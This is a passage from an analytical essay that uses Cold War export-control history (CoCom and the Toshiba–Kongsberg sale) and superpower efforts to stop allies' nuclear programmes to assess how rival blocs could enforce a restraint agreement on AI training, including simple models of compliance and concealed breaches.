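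CSIS raises two further obstacles. It argues that the Netherlands and Japan can't impose controls beyond the Wassenaar list on their own. Both did so in 2023, so this claim is too strong, but broader controls might still require new legislation. CSIS also reports that the US export-control agency has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier deals and has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments. A leader with too few people to negotiate with its allies may come to rely on threats, which require fewer staff.

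The timetable would be a serious problem for an AI restraint agreement. A law that gave an ally 240 days to correct its conduct would allow nearly eight months of forbidden training. A country that cheated two years into Gan's pause would need less time than that to overtake its rival.

### American chip sales to China

The United States restricted its own companies in October 2022 partly to show allies that it would bear the costs it was asking of them. That claim was weaker by the end of 2025. The administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chip to China in return for 25% of the revenue, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times. A few weeks earlier, Congress had dropped a bill to give American buyers priority for such chips.

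The Dutch lawmaker Bart Groothuis complained that Washington wanted to block sales of European machines to China while letting American firms sell AI chips there, and a Dutch minister made the same objection in November. CNAS supports the MATCH Act but calls it "a hard ask" to expect allied firms to give up Chinese revenue while American firms sell freely, and it advises Washington to tighten its own chip controls too.

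The complaint is about effectiveness as well as fairness. If China can buy good AI chips from Nvidia, denying it the machines to make similar chips protects the allies less, while ASML loses just as many sales. The revenue share adds to the problem because it suggests that the American government will accept a security risk for enough money. An ally might then reasonably ask what payment would make its own sales acceptable.

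The US government has also been divided. While the White House pursued better relations with Beijing, members of Congress drafted laws to stop it from trading controls away. According to CNAS, allies have come to see American controls as negotiable. The division matters because the earlier comparison of two blocs with many states assumed that each bloc's leader acts as one player. An ally that hears different demands from the president and Congress can wait to see which prevails.

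American policy was changing again by December 2026. Nvidia said it had stopped selling the licensed H200s. The same defence package was due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. If both measures pass, Washington's demands on its allies will be closer to its demands on its own companies. The Dutch objection to American jurisdiction would remain, but the charge of a double standard would be much weaker.

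The same test would apply to an agreement with China over AI training. If the bloc's leader used every exception for its own laboratories, or sold them exemptions, it would struggle to hold a Dutch or Japanese laboratory to the strict text.

### Beijing's separate dealings with the allies

On 25 November 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to keep the MATCH Act from passing. He also met his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense* that their joint declaration reaffirmed the importance of consultations between the two countries on export controls and continued contact over semiconductors. The newspaper has an interest in publicizing a split between allies, but Reuters also reported Berendsen's remarks.

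China can also punish allies separately, as it did over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch company that makes simple chips. In September 2025, the United States announced that its trade blacklist, which included Nexperia's owner, would also cover companies at least half owned by listed ones. The Dutch government then took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a step CSIS attributes partly to the American rule. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The resulting shortages disrupted manufacturers well beyond the Netherlands and shut down Honda plants in Mexico.

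The United States contributed to the pressure on the Dutch government, but much of China's retaliation fell on Dutch and other foreign companies. The United States later delayed its ownership rule as part of a truce with China, and the White House announced that China would let Nexperia's exports resume. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after separate talks with Chinese officials. No single government had negotiated with China on behalf of the bloc.

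China has since made such pressure easier to apply. In April 2026, it issued regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions powers in one framework for supply-chain security. CSIS expects the MATCH Act to make China more likely to use these regulations. It also expects the Netherlands to be exposed, because the country depends on Chinese imports for advanced manufacturing. According to the German market report *ASML Aktie* (2026), citing NL Times, the Dutch minister was less worried. After his own talks, he saw no sign that China would retaliate, because Beijing regarded the bill as an American matter.

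If that is Beijing's view, it is treating the Netherlands as a country Washington is coercing, not as part of a bloc that answers for its members. China has good reason to do so in a contest over exports, since every ally it wins over weakens the controls. In a restraint agreement, however, it would want Washington to have enough authority to stop a Dutch training run, though it might still hope to loosen the alliance in trade or defence.

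Direct talks between Beijing and an ally could help clear up a false alarm if the ally had technical evidence that Washington lacked. They could also produce conflicting answers to the same complaint. For example, Washington might tell Beijing that a Dutch laboratory had broken the limit and then stopped, while The Hague insisted that the laboratory had never broken it. Beijing would have to decide which government to believe, and the laboratory would have a reason to appeal to whichever was more lenient. Negotiators could reduce this risk by including the ally in every inquiry but requiring the bloc to give one joint reply.

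They would also have to decide who covers the losses when China punishes an ally for following the bloc's leader. The Netherlands had little assurance of American help with the costs of the Nexperia affair, and the MATCH Act as introduced only requires officials to assess incentives for allies. An ally that expects to bear China's retaliation alone has reason to comply slowly and maintain its own talks with Beijing.

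## CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The Cold War provides evidence about correcting an ally's breach, which the chip-tool case of 2023 does not. From 1949 to 1994, the United States led the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments agreed which goods to withhold from the Soviet Union and other communist states. In the early 1980s, companies in two member countries, Japan and Norway, sold the Soviet Union machines suited to making quiet submarine propellers. The United States took years to discover the sales, and Japan took about another year to admit them.

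### A committee without a treaty

By 1988, CoCom had 16 members: the United States, 14 other NATO countries and Japan. They met secretly in Paris. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls their arrangement a gentlemen's agreement because no treaty obliged members to follow the committee's decisions.

The members kept three common lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. They did not publish the lists, partly to keep sensitive information from Moscow and partly to protect governments from opposition at home.

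A government that wanted to let a company sell a listed item to the Soviet Union first had to ask the other CoCom members for an exception. They had 18 days to answer and could take two more weeks. Decisions had to be unanimous, so a single objection was enough for a refusal. Each government could decide alone on items in the less sensitive half of the industrial list.

The committee had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It could not punish a member, so enforcement depended on each country's licensing office, customs service and police. Each government also decided for itself whether a sale needed to go to the committee.

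CoCom could penalise a country for following its rules. In 1976, an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government asked CoCom for an exception, arguing that a French company was already selling similar ones. The French had never sought CoCom's approval and did not admit to the sales, so the committee refused the American request.

### What the United States did as leader

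American preferences dominated CoCom's early lists. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) attributes this to the allies' dependence on American aid after the Second World War. The US Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off aid to any country that allowed strategic exports to communist states. By the 1980s, the allies had recovered, made their own advanced technology and wanted shorter lists. They also suspected Washington of defining listed products to restrict European and Japanese exports but not American ones.

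The United States controlled more goods than CoCom did. According to Wrubel, only 124 of the 214 categories on the American list matched CoCom's list. The United States was also the only member that required foreign companies to get its permission before re-exporting certain American goods, which some allies regarded as infringing their sovereignty.

The United States had the alliance's strongest intelligence services but was reluctant to act on what they found. Wrubel writes that until the Toshiba affair, it ignored its allies' evasions because it feared that pressing them might destroy CoCom. An American-led AI bloc could face the same choice between confronting an ally over evasions and keeping it in the bloc.

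### How the companies got their licences

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, made milling machines, which cut metal with a rotating tool. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the tool or the metal. A propeller blade curves in several directions, so a machine needs many axes working together to cut it smoothly, and a smoother propeller makes less noise. CoCom barred sales of milling machines with more than two axes to the Soviet bloc.

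In the mid-1970s, Toshiba turned down a Soviet offer to buy advanced milling machines, then saw a French company apparently fill the order. When the Soviets came back in 1979 and 1980, the president of Toshiba Machine told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business". These details come from an American law firm's investigation, commissioned by Toshiba and summarised in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Toshiba had an interest in blaming a rival, but if the account is right, an unpunished breach in one allied country helped persuade a company in another to cheat.

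In April 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four nine-axis machines, each two storeys high, for $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model for civilian use in Leningrad. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its computers were for less capable machines.

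Toshiba Machine's application named a model that did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but Wrubel reports that no MITI inspector questioned the application or noticed that a different machine left the country. When Soviet engineers visited the factory, Toshiba's staff demonstrated only simple functions during working hours and showed them the rest after everyone else had gone home.

Two of the machines were running in a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983. Toshiba Machine also sold four five-axis machines disguised as drilling machines, and these were working by late 1984.

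CoCom's paperwork was poorly suited to catching the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale because its import certificates and delivery checks were meant to stop a buyer in a friendly country from secretly passing goods on to Moscow. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg openly named Leningrad as the destination but lied about what they were sending.

### How Japan's first inquiry failed

An employee of Wako Koeki, the small Japanese trading company that had put the Soviets in touch with Toshiba Machine, eventually exposed the sale. His written statement reached MITI, and Japanese officials said he also wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials instead said they had worked out what happened from a series of clues. Both accounts may be true. In neither did the Japanese or Norwegian licensing authorities discover the sale.

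MITI's first inquiry failed. Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story, while employees burned documents in the factory furnaces. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the ministry accepted the company's denials without question.

American intelligence was also slow to settle the matter. The table follows a chronology in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an officer's personal account written for the agency's journal.

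| Date | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1986 | Receives first intelligence and raises it with Tokyo | Denies the allegations |
| December 1986 | Returns with fuller intelligence | Rejects it, using information from Toshiba |
| January 1987 | Announces its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris | |
| February–March 1987 | | Denies involvement again |
| April 1987 | Press reports increase interest in Congress | Opens an investigation |
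| May–July 1987 | House and Senate approve differing sanctions | Admits the violation and revises its procedures |

The United States got its first intelligence about the sale about five years after the contract, and more than two years after the first machines were running. Japan took roughly another year to admit the breach. In Gan's example, a country that cheated from the start of a pause could overtake its rival in 12 months, so a delay as long as Japan's denials would alone have given it about enough time.

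Norway began a serious investigation soon after the CoCom meeting, but Japan began one only after newspapers reported the story and Congress took an interest. Police then questioned Toshiba Machine's employees until they learned the truth, which suggests that MITI's inquiry had failed as much from lack of effort as from lack of evidence.

MITI both promoted and licensed exports, and it had few people for licensing. In a study of Japan's export controls, the Nomos Corporation counts 40 staff working on licensing and strategic trade at the start of the 1987 financial year. Norway had six licensing officials, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488. Japan's system relied on companies to describe their goods truthfully.

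The United States had good reason to uncover this breach, because the machines threatened its own navy. A bloc leader with less at stake might accept an ally's first denial and pass it on to China in good faith, as Japan passed Toshiba's denial on to the United States in 1986. To China, that mistake would look like an attempt to protect the ally.

Washington could also find one sale without knowing about the others. Norwegian police concluded that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy, Britain and Japan of re-exporting such equipment. Only West Germany responded to Norway's requests for cooperation, as the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed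 by Norway* reported, and officials at Norway's trade ministry had destroyed important documents.

### Penalties and reforms

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which King's College London says cost it an estimated $100 million or more. The heads of both Toshiba Machine and its parent company resigned. In March 1988, a court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen (about $15,700), less than a thousandth of the price of the nine-axis machines, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. Prosecutors could charge the defendants only over parts and software supplied later, because the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sale had expired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

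Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager with giving false information and proposed extending its own time limit from two years to ten. Japan raised its limit to five years and increased its licensing staff to 103. Its 1987 reform also allowed export controls for international peace and security. In 1969, a Tokyo court had ruled that MITI could restrict exports only for economic reasons, so CoCom's rules were not a valid ground for refusing a licence. MITI had kept applying them, and exporters rarely objected.

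In the United States, members of Congress smashed Toshiba products on the Capitol lawn, and the Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed the ban because it feared that other countries would retaliate and that allies would become less willing to take part in CoCom. Large American companies also lobbied against it, because some of them depended on Toshiba for parts. The sanctions that became law in August 1988 were weaker than Congress had first proposed. Bown explains that cutting the US military off from the two companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles, would have been costly and dangerous.

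The same law allowed heavier penalties for future violations. Washington could ban imports from an offending foreign company, and the attorney general could sue the company for the cost of restoring America's military position. Bown points out that harsher penalties for selling listed products would make allies less willing to add products to the list, and the unanimity rule let any ally block an addition. A bloc leader would face a similar problem if it set penalties before its allies agreed to the limits.

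In August 1987, the CIA reported strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Corporation itself had committed another breach by transferring microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied any wrongdoing. According to the CIA officer's account, State Department officials had earlier sped up intelligence that helped them press Japan. Once the agency's reports began to hurt their case against sanctions, they insisted that every analysis represent the whole intelligence community, knowing that this would cause delays. When the evidence was ambiguous, politics in Washington affected how quickly warnings reached the people who had to act on them.

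### Did the sale make Soviet submarines quieter?

One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had advanced Soviet propeller development by seven to ten years and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion in response. Bown cites an estimate of $8 billion for new tracking technology. Published estimates range from $1 billion to $100 billion.

Toshiba argued that the Soviets already had the technology. Its employees had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union when they installed Toshiba's in 1983, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. An American government source replied that the submarines became quiet only after Toshiba's machines arrived. But by March 1988, American officials had given conflicting accounts of whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

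The Soviets also had help from John Walker, an American who spied for them and had revealed how well the US Navy could track their submarines by sound. This told them what they needed to fix, and they made some advances themselves. *Taking Toshiba Public* (Warrock, 1988) notes that different parts of the American government drew widely different conclusions about the sale's effect from the same undisputed facts.

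The machines probably helped, but the evidence doesn't establish how much. Toshiba Machine had broken the rules either way, because its machines had nine axes and the limit was two. This clear technical limit let the allies agree that a breach had occurred while they still disagreed about the damage.

### When the allies followed and when they refused

The United States and its allies had their sharpest dispute over goods that were not on CoCom's lists. In the early 1980s, European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982, he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American licences, even where they had already signed contracts.

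Britain, France, West Germany and Italy refused to comply, and France ordered companies to deliver. Washington penalised several of the companies but lifted its sanctions in November, and the pipeline went ahead. Reagan had also weakened his position by ending an American embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981, which meant he was asking European manufacturers to give up Soviet business while American farmers could keep theirs.

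The same allies were cooperating with Washington on other matters. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, they had agreed to stop granting exceptions for sales of listed goods to the Soviet Union. In January 1982, CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years and began a thorough review of its lists, according to the US National Academies.

Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* explains the contrast by distinguishing a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary goods with military uses, from economic warfare, which tries to weaken its whole economy. The allies broadly supported the first but rejected the pipeline sanctions as a return to the second. They also had different economic interests in the trade, according to Mastanduno's *CoCom and American Export Control Policy* (1990). Commerce with the communist bloc made up only 1.7% of American exports, but 2% to 6%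 of the larger European countries' trade.

The pipeline sanctions had a weaker military justification than CoCom's lists and cost Europe more, and Washington imposed them without agreement. The dispute doesn't show which of these differences mattered most, but the allies' cooperation in the same year shows that they were not simply unwilling to accept American leadership.

After the Toshiba affair, CoCom's members tightened its rules and shortened its list of controlled products, as *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* reported in January 1988. This fits Lind and Mastanduno's finding in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that control regimes tend to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages defection. An AI bloc might likewise get better compliance from a few limits on the largest training runs than from a long list of restricted research.

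Scholars disagree about how well CoCom worked overall. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that it did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, judges the controls successful but says the communist economies' isolation helped considerably. Both could be right if the Soviets eventually obtained the technology but the controls delayed them and raised its cost.

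### From CoCom to Wassenaar

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and its members disbanded it in 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement followed in 1996. Bown considers it weaker than CoCom because it includes Russia, requires unanimity and has the narrower aim of keeping certain goods from rogue states and terrorists.

The members also gave up their power to block each other's sales. Under CoCom, a single government, such as the United States, could refuse another's request for an exception. Wassenaar's members make their own licensing decisions and share information about some sales and refusals. They still have to agree unanimously on the common lists, so Russia can block additions, an obstacle the Dutch faced in 2023.

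## How the superpowers kept allies from building nuclear weapons

The superpowers' efforts to keep their allies from building nuclear weapons are the closest Cold War case to a bargain in which two rivals each restrain their own side. When the United States stopped an ally from building these weapons, the Soviet Union gained, because they would probably have been aimed at Soviet targets. Moscow likewise held back allies whose bombs would have threatened the West. By contrast, the Soviet Union lost when the United States stopped an ally from selling it machine tools.

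More than 30 states have explored building nuclear weapons, but only nine have them now. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 let the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their nuclear weapons, while all other members promised not to acquire any. Many allies also had a security guarantee, a superpower's promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In practice, they received this guarantee partly in exchange for going without a bomb.

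### Why each superpower needed the other to act

Some scholars see the NPT as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Others see it as a cartel that the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine the two views in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). In their theory, most states comply willingly because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers, but the superpowers have to coerce the few that want the bomb anyway.

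A made-up example shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose a superpower gains 5 if its rival's allies stay non-nuclear, and loses 1 in money and goodwill for each determined ally it forces to give up the bomb. Forcing three allies leaves it better off, but forcing ten doesn't, so coercion is worthwhile only when most states comply willingly. If the rival lets its own allies arm, the gain of 5 disappears, and forcing even three leaves the superpower worse off. Each superpower therefore polices its allies only while it expects the other to do the same, like the towns that fined their own merchants.

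The superpowers did not push for a treaty in the 1950s because, until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, this changed after France and China defied their patrons and the superpowers concluded that a nuclear ally was harder to lead. *Article Review Forum 68*, in which Maddux and Macdonald (2017) and three other scholars discuss the theory, explains that the word "collusion" was chosen because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of certain states.

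Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or broke it, and found support for their predictions. They also document how both superpowers pressed reluctant states to join and withheld help from states that wanted a bomb. But the superpowers could have reacted alike for separate reasons, so the similarity doesn't prove that Washington disciplined an ally because it expected Moscow to do the same.

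### What restraint costs

Coe and Vaynman explain why the leaders cooperate. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the nuclear powers as a single player and asks how they get everyone else to comply. He imagines pairs of rival states. A state that builds the bomb while its rival does not gains *z* in influence, which the rival loses, and building it costs *c*. The nuclear powers offer each state a payment *a* for disarming and threaten it with a sanction *d* for refusing to join. The state accepts if

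*a* + *d* ≥ *z* − *c*.

If the bomb is worth 10 and costs 4, for example, the payment and the sanction must add up to at least 6.

Offering every state the same treaty terms saves negotiating time, but the benefits must be large enough to satisfy the most reluctant member, so the others get more than they need. Separate deals avoid this excess but take longer to negotiate. Verdier shows that the most efficient solution combines the two. States with little to lose join on the treaty's terms alone, states with more at stake need a separate guarantee or threat, and the most determined states stay out and face sanctions. He finds a statistical relation of this kind in which states joined the NPT.

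Sweden belonged to the first group. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on West Germany. South Korea and Taiwan belonged to the second group, and Israel, India and Pakistan to the third.

A state might also join, take the payment and cheat. If a cheat escapes detection with probability *q*, and otherwise loses the payment and suffers a sanction *s*, it complies when (1 − *q*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*. False alarms raise the price further. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state with probability *f* and it suffers the same penalty. The condition becomes

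(1 − *q* − *f*)(*a* + *s*) ≥ *z* − *c*.

If the bomb is worth the same but an ally has a 50% chance of escaping detection, the payment and sanction must total 12. A 10% chance of a false accusation raises the total to 15, because an honest ally can no longer be sure of the payment. A leader that clears up false alarms would therefore also spend less on keeping its allies loyal.

### West Germany and the multilateral force

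West Germany had no secret bomb program for the United States to uncover. In 1954, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that his country would not make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but the promise did not cover weapons made elsewhere. In 1957 and 1958, the French, West German and Italian defence ministers planned to work together on nuclear weapons, but Charles de Gaulle ended the collaboration after he returned to power.

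The United States first tried to satisfy its allies by sharing nuclear weapons with them. In the late 1950s, it placed more of these weapons with NATO forces in Europe. In 1960, a congressional committee inspecting the bases found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak. The United States then proposed a multilateral force. In the best-known version, crews from several NATO countries would have sailed 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles, and the United States could have vetoed any launch.

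Moscow saw the fleet as West Germany's first step towards a bomb and would not accept a non-proliferation treaty that allowed it. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964. Two years later, the superpowers agreed on the wording of the NPT's first article, which forbids nuclear powers to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. American weapons could stay in Europe under American control, and West Germany got a permanent place in a new NATO group that discussed nuclear planning. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

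The Soviet Union worried more about a West German bomb than about most others. In a document quoted in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, a Soviet diplomat said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension.

In this case, Washington gave up a planned fleet that its ally West Germany wanted, partly because Moscow demanded it. But Washington didn't want a West German bomb either. It also cancelled its own plan before the fleet existed, which is easier than making an ally dismantle something it already has.

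### South Korea's reprocessing plant

In the mid-1970s, South Korea had more cause to doubt the American security guarantee, because the United States had withdrawn from Vietnam and was improving relations with China. Seoul started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. Such a plant separates plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel.

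After India's nuclear test in May 1974, American analysts began checking what other countries were buying and found that South Korea's purchases fitted a weapons programme. By 1975, American officials were confident that South Korea had such a programme. They feared that a South Korean bomb would alarm Japan and lead the Soviet Union or China to promise North Korea nuclear support.

American officials took a direct approach with South Korea because they thought it would work. The country depended on the United States for trade, loans, nuclear supplies and military protection. The United States made loans for the nuclear industry conditional on South Korea ratifying the NPT and threatened to cut military aid of $225 million a year. According to Verdier, it also threatened to stop deliveries of fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction, and promised to keep its troops in the country.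 To avoid officially accusing South Korea, American officials spoke privately to possible suppliers and authorised leaks about the weapons programme to newspapers.

Ratifying the NPT in April 1975 did not stop South Korea from pursuing the French plant. It suspended those talks in January 1976 and the formal weapons programme that December. The pressure did not end all secret work, however. In 2004 the government disclosed that scientists had separated a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982 and enriched some uranium in 2000. Both experiments were far too small to produce a bomb, but an ally that has stopped a large programme can evidently still hide a small one from the leader of its bloc.

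### Taiwan's two attempts

Taiwan began working towards a nuclear weapon after China tested one in 1964. Its nuclear research institute bought a Canadian reactor of the kind that produced plutonium for India's test and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976, American intelligence reports suggested that the institute was secretly reprocessing fuel. Washington supplied Taiwan's arms and the fuel for its power stations, which gave Washington strong leverage. That September, Taiwan promised not to reprocess.

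American experts visited the institute the next year and were not satisfied. Under pressure from Washington, Taiwan shut the reactor for a time and dismantled the reprocessing equipment. The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1979 and let their defence treaty lapse a year later. By the 1980s, some of the weapons work had resumed.

This time the evidence came from Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, whom the CIA had recruited. He left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then demanded that Taiwan close the reactor for good, and Taiwan agreed.

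The United States was unusually well placed to stop Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme because it controlled the fuel, could send inspectors and had a spy near the top. Stopping the work still took 12 years and two rounds of pressure. If an ally promised Washington that it had ended a forbidden AI project, Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask what checks Washington had made since the promise.

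### The Soviet Union's allies

The Soviet Union's most serious failure to restrain an ally was with China. In 1957, Moscow agreed to help the Chinese nuclear programme and promised a sample bomb. As the two governments fell out, it withdrew the promise in 1959 and its experts in 1960, but China carried on. By the summer of 1963, China no longer heeded its bloc leader, but President John F. Kennedy still sent an envoy to Moscow with instructions to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not take up the idea, and China tested its own weapon in 1964.

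Moscow had more success in Eastern Europe, where it had troops and offered a nuclear guarantee. Verdier counts Romania as the one possible exception. Its leaders kept their distance from Moscow and sought nuclear technology in the West, which reduced their dependence on Soviet supplies. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), a review of new archival work, describes a 1975 meeting at which a senior Chinese official told his Romanian counterpart that Washington regarded treaties as pieces of paper it could tear up, and the Romanian agreed that many treaties had been worth no more than that.

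Romania had joined the NPT by then, but in 1985 its scientists secretly separated a small amount of plutonium, too little for a weapon. Neither bloc's leader nor international inspectors caught it at the time. Romania's new government reported it to the inspectors after the communist regime fell.

Soviet policy also changed with Soviet interests. In the late 1960s, India's criticism of the NPT annoyed Moscow because it might encourage West Germany to stay out of the treaty. By the time India tested a nuclear device in 1974, West Germany had accepted the treaty and India was a useful counterweight to China, so Moscow did not criticise the test. A researcher cited in Maddux and Macdonald's forum concludes that strategic aims influenced Soviet policy towards India more than any general principle did.

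Historians know less about the Soviet side than about the American one. Eliza Gheorghe complains that one of the studies she reviews does not trace how Soviet thinking developed, so it is unclear how far the superpowers colluded.

### Moscow's warning about South Africa

In August 1977, the Soviet Union asked the West to deal with a suspected breach on the Western side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that his country had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa and asked for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). South Africa was not an American treaty ally, but it was anti-communist and bought much of its nuclear equipment from the United States and France.

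A Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert about a week before. South Africa had drilled two shafts there, 750 feet deep, for underground explosions, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. The Americans seem to have had similar images but told Britain about them only after Brezhnev wrote to the British prime minister on 8 August.

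American officials were doubtful at first. In a draft reply of 10 August, published by the National Security Archive, they wrote that they had no evidence of a South African weapon and asked for the site's coordinates and size. By 13 August, they accepted that they might soon have to act without being certain. According to a memo in the Archive's collection, no conclusive information would arrive soon, but immediate action was needed because delay might let South Africa explode a device and because the Soviet Union and other countries expected Washington to move first.

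The next day, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the French foreign minister that American intelligence had confirmed a facility with many features of an underground test site. In his message, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977), Vance appealed to France as the other main supplier of South Africa's nuclear industry. Britain and West Germany joined the effort.

On 19 August, Vance (1977) set out the evidence to the South Africans in *Letter, US Secretary of State Vance to South African Foreign Minister Botha*, and the American ambassador passed on Carter's warning that a test would have "most serious consequences" for relations. Four days later, Carter publicly called for international safeguards (Wilson Center, *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US on President Carter's Press*, 1977). South Africa denied that it was developing a weapon and declared that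 it would not conduct a nuclear test of any kind, according to another cable held by the Wilson Center.

Carter's warning came 11 days after Brezhnev's letter to Britain, whereas Japan took about a year to admit the Toshiba sale. The Soviet Union had given the Americans something specific to look for, which they could check with their own satellites. Moscow also left it to governments with some influence in South Africa to apply the pressure. A White House official quoted in Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain* said that Moscow had no relations with the South African government and took no part beyond its exchanges with Washington.

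Moscow did not rely on Washington alone, however. It gave similar warnings to Britain, France and West Germany, asking the West to correct the breach. Its news agency, Tass, then publicly accused the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa get the bomb, as the State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977) notes.

South Africa did not carry out the test, but it went on to build six bombs, which it dismantled around 1990. The warning had stopped only the part of the programme that satellites could see. In September 1979, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern oceans that looked like a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one, but many intelligence analysts disagreed. Carter's government had good reason to prefer the harmless explanation, and outsiders could not tell how much that had influenced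 the finding.

South Africa's denial may have made it easier for the country to give way. *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Watson Institute, 2021) summarises research by Reid Pauly, who argues that governments caught seeking a bomb are more likely to comply if they can deny breaking the rules. Nuclear technology makes such denial possible because much of it has civilian uses. AI chips also have civilian uses, so a bloc leader might end a breach fastest by letting an ally call a forbidden training run a misunderstanding. However, the rival bloc would then have no admission to show that the leader had caught a real breach.

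### The programmes that Washington tolerated

The superpowers failed to stop some allies from building nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 despite American reluctance to help, and China tested one in 1964, four years after Moscow withdrew its experts. The NPT then recognised both as nuclear powers, under a rule written to accommodate the allies that the superpowers could no longer stop.

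Israel got a similar exemption in practice, though not in the treaty. In 1961, the United States expected Israel to have a nuclear weapon by 1966 or 1967. The United States offered security guarantees and aid and threatened to reduce its support, but this failed. By 1969, American officials had concluded that Israel had the bomb, and President Richard Nixon reached an understanding with Prime Minister Golda Meir. Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up.

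In work reviewed in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller find similar deals with South Africa and Pakistan. They argue that Washington still held to its policy and, having failed to stop these programmes, tried to prevent tests and declarations that might lead other countries to follow. Hal Brands, another reviewer, agrees that American pressure helped keep South Africa's weapons secret until the country gave them up, but he doubts that opposition to Pakistan's programme was as steady as they suggest.

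After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply Afghan fighters. Defence Secretary Harold Brown said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but "we will now set that aside for the time being". The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan in 1990, the year after Soviet troops left Afghanistan. The timing suggests that Washington cared about the programme throughout but gave the war priority while it lasted.

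### Why an enforcer hides a breach

Political scientists have modelled why an enforcer might hide a violation. In their model, the United States discovers that one country is cheating, but a second country doesn't know. If the second country finds out, it may arm too, either because it feels threatened or because it concludes that nobody takes the rules seriously any more.

Suppose that Washington loses 1 for each country that breaks the rules, and 0.1 for the trouble of keeping a breach secret. If exposure would make the offending country stop, Washington loses nothing by publishing what it knows. But if that country would carry on regardless and a second would copy it, Washington loses 2 by exposing the breach and only 1.1 by hiding it. Washington therefore hides a breach when exposure wouldn't end it and would lead another country to copy it.

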